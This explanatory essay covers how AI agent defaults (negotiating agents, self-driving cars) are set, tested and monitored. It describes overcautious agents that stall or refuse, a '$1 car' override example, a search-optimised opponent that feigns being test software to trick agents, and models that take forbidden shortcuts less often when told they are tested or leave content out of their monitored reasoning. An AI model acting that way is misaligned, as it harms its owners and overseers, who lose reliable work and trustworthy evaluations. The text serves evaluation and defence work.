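Suppose a simulated car waiting to cross a street loses 10 points whenever it moves within 5 metres of a vehicle whose intent is unclear, and 0.1 points for each second of delay. It will wait up to 100 seconds to avoid the 10-point penalty. If each practice run ends after 60 seconds, waiting to the end loses only 6 points, so the car never crosses and relies on a time limit that won't exist on a real street.

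People who rate an agent's behaviour can make the same mistake. A rater sees the harm when an agent pays a dishonest seller, but not the good deal it missed by refusing to pay anyone.

Anthropic has tried to guard against this in the document it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) states that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and lists asking too many questions during simple tasks among the faults of an overcautious model. It also warns that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's behaviour much more widely. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help even when it isn't in the person's interest could conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. Something similar could happen to an agent whose training rewards stopping whenever it is unsure.

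It is better to say which harms to avoid. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models that are unsure of a user's goals to minimise the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. An agent can follow this and still act, as long as someone can undo what it does. The *Model Spec* also tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. Defaulting to inaction is sensible for an assistant answering questions but would be a poor rule for a self-driving car in moving traffic.

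### Developers' instructions about other agents

Both companies' documents cover what a model should do when it meets another agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. An AI agent negotiating for someone else is a "non-principal agent".

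Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to such agents if they are courteous too. Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, and can treat them with suspicion if they prove adversarial or have bad intentions. When Claude negotiates with a person, it should be honest and considerate toward them without representing their interests.

Under this conditional rule, the agent starts out friendly and then responds to how the counterpart behaves. The rule covers manners and trust but not how much to concede. A courteous agent could hold out for $500 or settle for $400, so the owner has to supply the limit and the concession schedule.

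OpenAI approaches the problem mainly by specifying whose instructions a model should follow. The model should treat text from tools, websites and quoted messages only as information, unless someone with authority has said otherwise. In one example, a customer tells a car-selling agent to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and the agent should refuse. OpenAI also wants models to judge how trustworthy a counterparty is before sending it anything, and to be wary if it asks for information the task doesn't need.

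The documents differ on bluffing. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, although it may withhold information. One reason they give is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an unusually repeated game, where a lie that helps once can damage trust later. Claude could therefore decline to reveal a seller's limit of $400 but shouldn't claim that the limit is $500. OpenAI prohibits agents from engaging in high-risk activities, including deception, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. That seems to leave an owner more room to permit a bluff, although other rules could still forbid it.

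An owner's prompt also affects the default. Yao and colleagues found that Gemini agents told to maximise their profit in the current round alone settled into the selfish equilibrium. When the prompt didn't mention how long the game would last, play became unstable, as if the agents were switching at random between short-term and long-term thinking. Agents given the cooperative prompt were told to match a low bid and punish exploitation. Yao and colleagues estimated that the weight these agents gave to the other side's payoff dropped almost to zero as soon as the other side deviated. An owner who wants a more forgiving agent should therefore say in the prompt how many offences to overlook.

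### Do models follow the instructions?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This last problem is especially relevant to defaults, since the agent will meet counterparts that its training didn't include.

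OpenAI published a set of test scenarios with that post and reports that its models' compliance has improved over time, though it says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. It designed the tests to cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples each. They help spot rules that models ignore, but they are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long negotiation where the counterpart is friendly for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth.

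Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In the grocery-haggling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made misleading sales claims, which seems inconsistent with a rule against deceiving people, although the buyer was another copy of the model, not a person. Written instructions probably change behaviour, since both companies train on them, but they don't guarantee an owner that the agent will comply.

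### Limits outside the model

An owner can get a stronger guarantee from a limit in ordinary code, such as the negotiating agent's price check, a top speed or a time to stop. The limit works the same way after the developer retrains the model, and anyone can read it and see what it will block.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they say rules make more sense when errors may be so severe that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment may give others a reason to manipulate the model. An agent facing a stranger of unknown intent is often in all three situations. The model still learns these rules, so they don't replace a check in code.

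OpenAI suggests recording an agent's permissions in a structured format, with fields for the tools it may use, the most it may spend and the latest time it may act. The platform running the agent can then enforce the record. Every record must include a timer after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. If the agent delegates work, the same limits apply to whoever does it, so it can't get around a $500 limit by asking five other agents to spend $500 each.

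A coded limit can use only what a program can measure. A program can compare a price with $400, but it can't easily distinguish a nervous buyer from a bluffing one, or make an exception for a $395 offer that is worth accepting because the buyer will collect the machine today. A model can be trained to use such details, and to adapt to a counterpart's conduct over many rounds in ways that would take a programmer months to write out. But a trained model's failures are harder to predict, as the collapse of two of the eight runs shows.

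It therefore makes sense to use a learned default for ordinary choices and a coded limit to prevent the worst outcomes. The seller's model can choose when to lower the price from $520 to $500, while the program rejects anything below $400. In a car, a learned policy can judge whether another driver is slowing down, while a separate braking rule keeps the car from entering a path it can't clear in time.

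A learned default and an automatic brake can interfere with each other during training. If the brake stops the simulated car before every collision, the car never experiences one and may learn to drive straight at other vehicles. The brake then has to work hundreds of times a day instead of once a month, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 becomes a serious danger. The developer can prevent this by subtracting points every time the brake intervenes and by practising in simulation with the brake switched off. After release, a rising number of interventions is an early sign that the learned default no longer suits the counterparts the agent meets.

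## Testing the default before and after release

A trained agent can fail against counterparts that were missing from its training, and a hand-written rule can fail against ones its designer never imagined. A test plan should therefore include several kinds of counterpart, starting with the cheapest to build:

1. Simple scripts that always yield, always hold firm, reciprocate or bluff.
2. A counterpart trained to do as well as possible against this particular agent.
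3. Copies of the agent.
4. Many copies at once, under stress.

An agent that fails against a script isn't ready for the later tests, which take much more computing and staff time.

### What to record

| Measure | At the junction | In a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Collisions per 10,000 encounters | Share of worthwhile deals that fail |
| Deadlocks | Encounters where nobody moves for 30 seconds | Talks where neither side changes its offer for several rounds |
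| Agent's loss to the best response | Extra delay, compared with meeting a fair counterpart | Lost profit, compared with meeting a fair counterpart |
| Exploiter's gain | Time a counterpart saves by pushing instead of behaving fairly | Profit it makes by pushing instead of behaving fairly |
| Costs to bystanders | Injuries, and delay to everyone behind | Harm to anyone who depends on the deal |

The tester has to define "fair" before the test starts. At the junction it could mean following the priority rule, and in the earlier sale it could mean agreeing to compromise. It's also better to report the five results separately, because speed could offset collisions in a combined score.

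### Scripted counterparts

This table uses the payoffs from the sale, and each script exposes a different mistake.

| Counterpart | Best reply | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | Hold firm, for $8 | Yielding, which earns $5 |
| Always holds firm | Yield, for $2 | Holding firm, which earns nothing |
| Reciprocates (tit-for-tat) | Keep yielding, for $5 a deal | Holding firm every time, which averages 80 cents over ten deals |
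| Bluffs (threatens to hold firm, but gives in if the agent does hold) | Hold firm, for $8 | Believing the threat, which earns $2 |

An owner who doesn't want to squeeze generous counterparts can accept $5 in the first row. Otherwise, an agent that always yields fails against two of the scripts, and one that always holds firm fails against the other two. This is good, because a fixed action shouldn't pass the test. The agent also needs something to observe before it commits, such as several rounds of offers, because a bluffer and a counterpart that really will hold firm start the same way.

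### Self-Driving Negotiator

Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, built a benchmark of this kind for language models. The model reads a description of a traffic scene and chooses every half second whether to proceed, yield or stop. The simulator gives the other road user a hidden intent, and the model sees only positions, speeds and recent movements. There are three scenarios:

- At a T-junction, the other car either drives through or brakes to let the model's car go.
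- At a crossing, a pedestrian either steps out or only feints.
- On a slip road, a car in the lane either makes room or doesn't.

Kumar ran each model for 200 episodes per scenario and scored what the car did, ignoring the model's explanation. He also ran fixed policies as a minimum baseline. This table shows the success rates of three of the six models and two of the fixed policies.

| | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
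|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Always proceed | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Always stop | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek's caution made it the best model at the junction but the worst with the pedestrian, a difference its average score doesn't show. In the pedestrian episodes, it braked for feints and then edged forward without clearing the crossing, so it ran out of time in 65% of them.

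Three of the six models had lower average success rates than a policy of always proceeding. However, success rates count stalls and collisions equally as failures. A car that always proceeded hit the pedestrian in 39% of episodes, so a tester who looked only at success rates would prefer a car that often hits pedestrians to one that waits too long.

Kumar also checked whether each model chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's hidden intent. At the junction, Mistral Small 3.2 chose the right one 92% of the time but succeeded in only 58% of episodes. It often failed because it acted at the wrong moment, which more training in reading other drivers wouldn't fix.

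In the hardest version of the junction, a committed driver bluffs by braking gently, as if to yield, then speeds up once the model's car moves. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek's from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini's stayed near 1.00, apparently because it waited until the other car had stopped. Random noise in the scene had made no difference, since a model can average it out over several turns. Testers should therefore vary when a cue appears and whether it is genuine. The exact drops are uncertain because the starting scores differ from those in the main results and so seem to come from separate, possibly smaller runs.

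The benchmark has other weaknesses. It is text-only, so it leaves out the difficulty of seeing and tracking other road users. One person designed the scenarios, the scoring and the scripted expert that serves as the performance ceiling. Kumar gives that expert's success rate at the junction as 0.89 in one place and 1.00 in another, so it is unclear whether the best models beat it. The car that always stops gets hit in 52% of junction episodes, which suggests it sometimes stops in the other car's path.

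All six models date from before 2026, and current ones may do much better, so the benchmark is now more useful as a design to copy than as a ranking of models.

### Why exploitability needs adapting

Tests against scripted opponents can't show how the agent will perform once someone has studied it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves. The usual remedy is to measure exploitability.

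*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the standard definition of exploitability in zero-sum games, which is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond what it would get in equilibrium. One number is enough in these games because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

In a game of chicken, one player's gain can differ from the other's loss. With the junction payoffs given earlier, a driver who pushes past a car that always brakes saves 3 seconds, and the car loses only 2. If neither brakes, both lose about 1,000.

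A common extension to other games is the average amount that each player could gain by changing only its own policy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* explains that this is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. In the sale, the agents are in equilibrium if one holds firm every time and the other yields every time, so the pair would get a perfect score of zero even though one of them gets only $2 from every deal.

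For games that aren't zero-sum, *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) takes the more useful approach of reporting the agent's own payoff against the opponent's best response. If the opponent has two equally good responses, the paper assumes it picks the one that is better for the agent.

A test can greatly overstate an agent's results if it assumes that a counterpart with two equally good options will choose the one that is better for the agent. Suppose a negotiating agent holds firm 60% of the time, and its counterpart averages $3.20 whether it yields or holds firm. The agent averages $6.80 if the counterpart yields, but only 80 cents if the counterpart holds firm. A tester should report the lower figure.

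Agents that hold firm score better even on a good measure of exploitability, so the tester also has to check how well copies of the agent do against each other. This table shows average results per deal.

| Default | Counterpart's best response | Exploiter's gain over yielding | Agent's payoff | Payoff when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Hold firm | $3 | $2 | $5 each |
| Always hold firm | Yield | $0 | $8 | $0 each |
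| Hold firm 65% of the time | Yield | $0 | $6.95 | $2.89 each |

A best response maximizes the opponent's own payoff, so testing against it can miss what an opponent who wants to hurt the agent would do. Such an opponent would hold firm against the second default and leave both sides with nothing. If the agent has enemies, the tester should also train an opponent whose reward is the agent's loss.

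### Training an exploiter

The tester can build an exploiter as in adversarial training, but without retraining the agent afterwards. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Profit is the Red Team* by searching for better prompts. Without being told which tricks to try, their program wrote variations of an opponent's instructions, played each against a fixed agent, kept the most profitable ones and repeated the process.

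In the bargaining game, two sides divide 100 points and each has costs of 30, so a deal creates a gain of 40. If either side refuses, both get zero. Before the search, the opponent averaged 20 to 22 points after costs against each of six models, or about half the gain. Afterwards it averaged between 39 and 65. An average above 40 means the model accepted losses it could have avoided by walking away.

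GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1 points per game, a loss that would have been missed if only the exploiting opponent's gain had been measured. By that measure GPT-5.2 did best, since the opponent averaged 39.1 against it. Every deal shares out exactly 40 points, so the two must have agreed in about 65% of games, and GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 points per deal.

Most of the tricks that worked looked like ordinary negotiation, with made-up deadlines and technical constraints. One opponent told the agent that the game calculated the agent's profit as the total minus the agent's share, so a smaller share was better. A price check outside the model would have blocked these losses.

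Wang and colleagues then had each model summarise its worst failures as a short list of rules and added the list to its prompt. Before this change, the models lost an average of 2 to 25 points. Afterwards they gained an average of 2 to 9, still well below the 20 points of an even split. These gains were against the same opponent. When the researchers searched again for tricks that worked on the improved agents, most of the agents held up, but a minority needed further rounds.

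Failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that an agent is safe. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent called Solly that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Exploiters, which are networks trained to beat Solly, averaged a reward of about 1.0 a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later versions. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, because a better exploiter might win more. A test report should therefore state how long the exploiter trained and what information it had.

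A test can also overstate how much an opponent can exploit a default. If the tester tries 100 opponents and reports the best score, that opponent may just have been lucky. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) avoids this by choosing each opponent's move from half of a model's replies and scoring it on the other half. The game was a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Against GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the fitted opponent earned 16% to 26% more than in equilibrium. When the models had a tool for generating random choices, the difference fell to between −1.5% and 6.6%. If a default relies on chance, as the junction rule's random waiting time does, ordinary code should generate the random number instead of the model.

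### Copies and unfamiliar partners

When the agent meets a copy of itself, the tester should check whether both ever go or both ever wait. The tester should also pair the agent with its previous version, because when an operator has updated half of its fleet, about half of the meetings between its cars are between an old version and a new one.

Agents trained with copies of themselves can become so used to those copies that they do badly with anyone else. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test suite designed around this problem. Developers can train their agents as much as they like in more than 50 simulated environments, but some of the partners in the test are new to the agents. Two of the environments are chicken games, and one of these is a repeated game between two players.

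Melting Pot varies the proportion of agents under test as well as their partners. In "visitor" mode, a few of the agents under test join a majority of strangers, while in "resident" mode they are the majority. In the sale, an agent that always holds firm earns an average of $7.20 a deal as a visitor in a market where nine in ten counterparts yield. If copies of it make up 70% of the market, only 27% of its counterparts yield, and its average falls to $2.16, less than the $2.81 it would then earn by yielding.

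Agapiou and colleagues score the agents mainly on their own returns, but suggest also recording what the strangers earn. If the strangers earn less after the agents arrive, the agents may be succeeding at their expense. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest for language-model agents in situations that are partly competitive and partly cooperative.

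### Many copies under stress

A default that works for two copies can still fail for hundreds, as when Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco in December 2025. Testers can find the limit by adding copies to a simulation until the default fails.

In the earlier blackout example, half of an 800-car fleet ended up stationary. A fleet of 300 would send only 30 requests a minute, which the same remote workers could handle, so a test of that size would not have revealed the problem. The risk can also rise sharply with the number of agents. In the simulated share market with varied decision times, crashes were occasional with 400 trading agents and almost certain with 600.

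The most useful measure is the harm to bystanders per copy of the agent. If doubling the number of cars more than doubles the total delay to other people, the cars are making each other's stops worse. The tester should also record how long the system takes to recover, and should simulate several failures at once, since a power cut may also slow the phone network and keep staff from getting to work.

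### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent has no collisions in n independent encounters. If its true collision rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n.

| Acceptable collision rate | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
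| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If an agent completed 200 episodes, the number Kumar used, without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. With one collision in 30,000 encounters, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 1 in 6,300, and the tester would need about 47,000 encounters in total to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. If the tester fixes the agent after a collision, the earlier clean encounters don't count towards the new version, because the new version didn't drive them.

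The encounters also have to be independent. If the tester replays 300 recorded encounters 100 times each and the outcome depends only on the recording, the test has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

Testers can run fewer encounters if they concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose one driver in 1,000 refuses to yield and the car could collide only with those drivers. To keep the overall collision rate below 1 in 10,000, the car must avoid collisions with more than nine in ten of them, and 30 encounters with such drivers without a collision are enough to show that it does. This works only if both assumptions hold, so testers still need many ordinary encounters to check that other drivers are as harmless as expected.

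None of this arithmetic works for counterparts that adapt, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate and a counterpart that finds a successful trick will repeat it. An agent might accept a false claim about the rules in only one of 30,000 ordinary conversations, but once buyers share the wording online, it could fail in every one. For adaptive counterparts, how hard the exploiter searched for a weakness is more informative than how many encounters the agent has had without failing.

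### Models that suspect a test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way after release. Recent findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their developers release them, make this harder to assume. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

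A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, so a tester has to measure separately how suspicion affects behaviour. One easy method is to run the same scenario with and without a hint that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one scenario and took a couple of days, and the author calls the results very tentative.

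Anthropic has published results from an automated review of its models' internal states, which concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company says little about which way the behaviour changed or by how much.

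Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests at OpenAI with similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and a wrong description of the purpose changed its results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

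An agent's guess about what a test measures could affect its default action more than its suspicion that it is being tested. A driving agent may brake for everyone if it thinks the test measures caution, but push ahead if it thinks the test measures speed. Testers can check for this by describing the task in several neutral ways and seeing whether the default changes.

Reading the agent's reasoning is a less reliable check than it used to be. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, as 凤凰网 describes, although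 they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. An agent may therefore suspect that it is being tested even if its reasoning never mentions a test.

Counterparts can also exploit an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. In one trade that Wang and colleagues studied, the optimised opponent pretended to be the test software and told the agent that its score would rise if it accepted quickly. Testers should include fake notices like this among their scripted bluffs.

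The best check is to compare the test results with real encounters. Before release, the agent can run in "shadow mode", in which it receives live data and chooses an action, but a person or the old default decides what happens. This shows whether its first choices match those it made in the tests, but not how counterparts would have responded. A limit in ordinary code doesn't need this comparison, because it works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

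### Monitoring after release

Evidence builds up quickly after release, although any failures now involve real people. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has 20 junction encounters a day, the fleet will have 30,000 in a day and a half. The operator should watch for changes in how counterparts behave as well as for collisions and lost deals.

| Agent | Signs that counterparts have begun to push | Comparison |
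|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Drivers cut in with smaller gaps; the car has to brake hard more often when it has priority | Human-driven cars on the same streets |
| Negotiating agent | Opening bids fall; more buyers wait for the final price | Returning buyers against first-time buyers |
| Market maker | Prices move against it more often just after it trades | The same assets in earlier months |

The comparison helps separate exploitation from other causes. If gaps shrink in front of every car in the city, traffic has probably become heavier. If returning buyers bid less than first-time buyers, they have probably learned how the agent concedes.

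An alarm threshold should be high enough that ordinary variation rarely crosses it. Suppose drivers normally force a fleet's cars to brake hard in 2% of encounters where the fleet's car has priority. In 10,000 such encounters a week, the expected number of hard stops is 200, with a standard deviation of 14. An alarm set three standard deviations above that, at 242, would go off by chance about once in 740 weeks. But an operator that tracks ten measures in 50 cities makes 500 such checks every week and would get a false alarm about every ten days. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations, or 256, would cut false alarms to less than one a year. Weather and holidays affect many encounters at once, so the real variation is larger, and the operator should estimate it from past weeks.

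A collision with a person is too serious for a statistical threshold. One should be enough to start an investigation.

### When to change the default

The break-even belief is a natural threshold for changing the default. In the sale, holding firm stops being worthwhile when fewer than 40% of counterparts concede. If 35 of the last 100 conceded, the true rate could be from about 26% to 44%, so the owner can't yet be confident that it is below 40%. If only 30 conceded, the range is about 21% to 39%, which is good evidence for a change. Waiting for that evidence costs little, because an agent that holds firm when the true rate is 35% loses only 25 cents a deal.

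The agent shouldn't switch to a softer default automatically, because counterparts could trigger the switch on purpose. Suppose one large buyer normally concedes and gets $2 a deal. It could refuse 100 deals in a row and lose $200. If the agent then switched to always yielding, the buyer would get $8 a deal by holding firm and recover its losses after 34 deals. A person should first check who has stopped conceding and whether they would gain from a softer default.

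The agent should be tested again after any change, even if the supplier has only released a new model and the owner's instructions are the same. A fix for one counterpart can make the agent worse with another. For example, a more cautious DeepSeek might do better with bluffing drivers but even worse with feinting pedestrians. The exploiter has to train again from the start, because the developer has just blocked its old tricks. The test set should include past failures, but passing them proves little once the developer has used them to write the fix.

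The operator can then give the new default to a small part of the fleet and compare it with the rest. If deadlocks normally happen in 1% of encounters, it takes about 2,300 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. Detecting rare failures takes far more encounters, so the operator should keep the old version ready to restore. It should also keep checking for the problem the new default was meant to fix. Waymo's recall over school buses, for example, may not have solved the problem it was meant to address.
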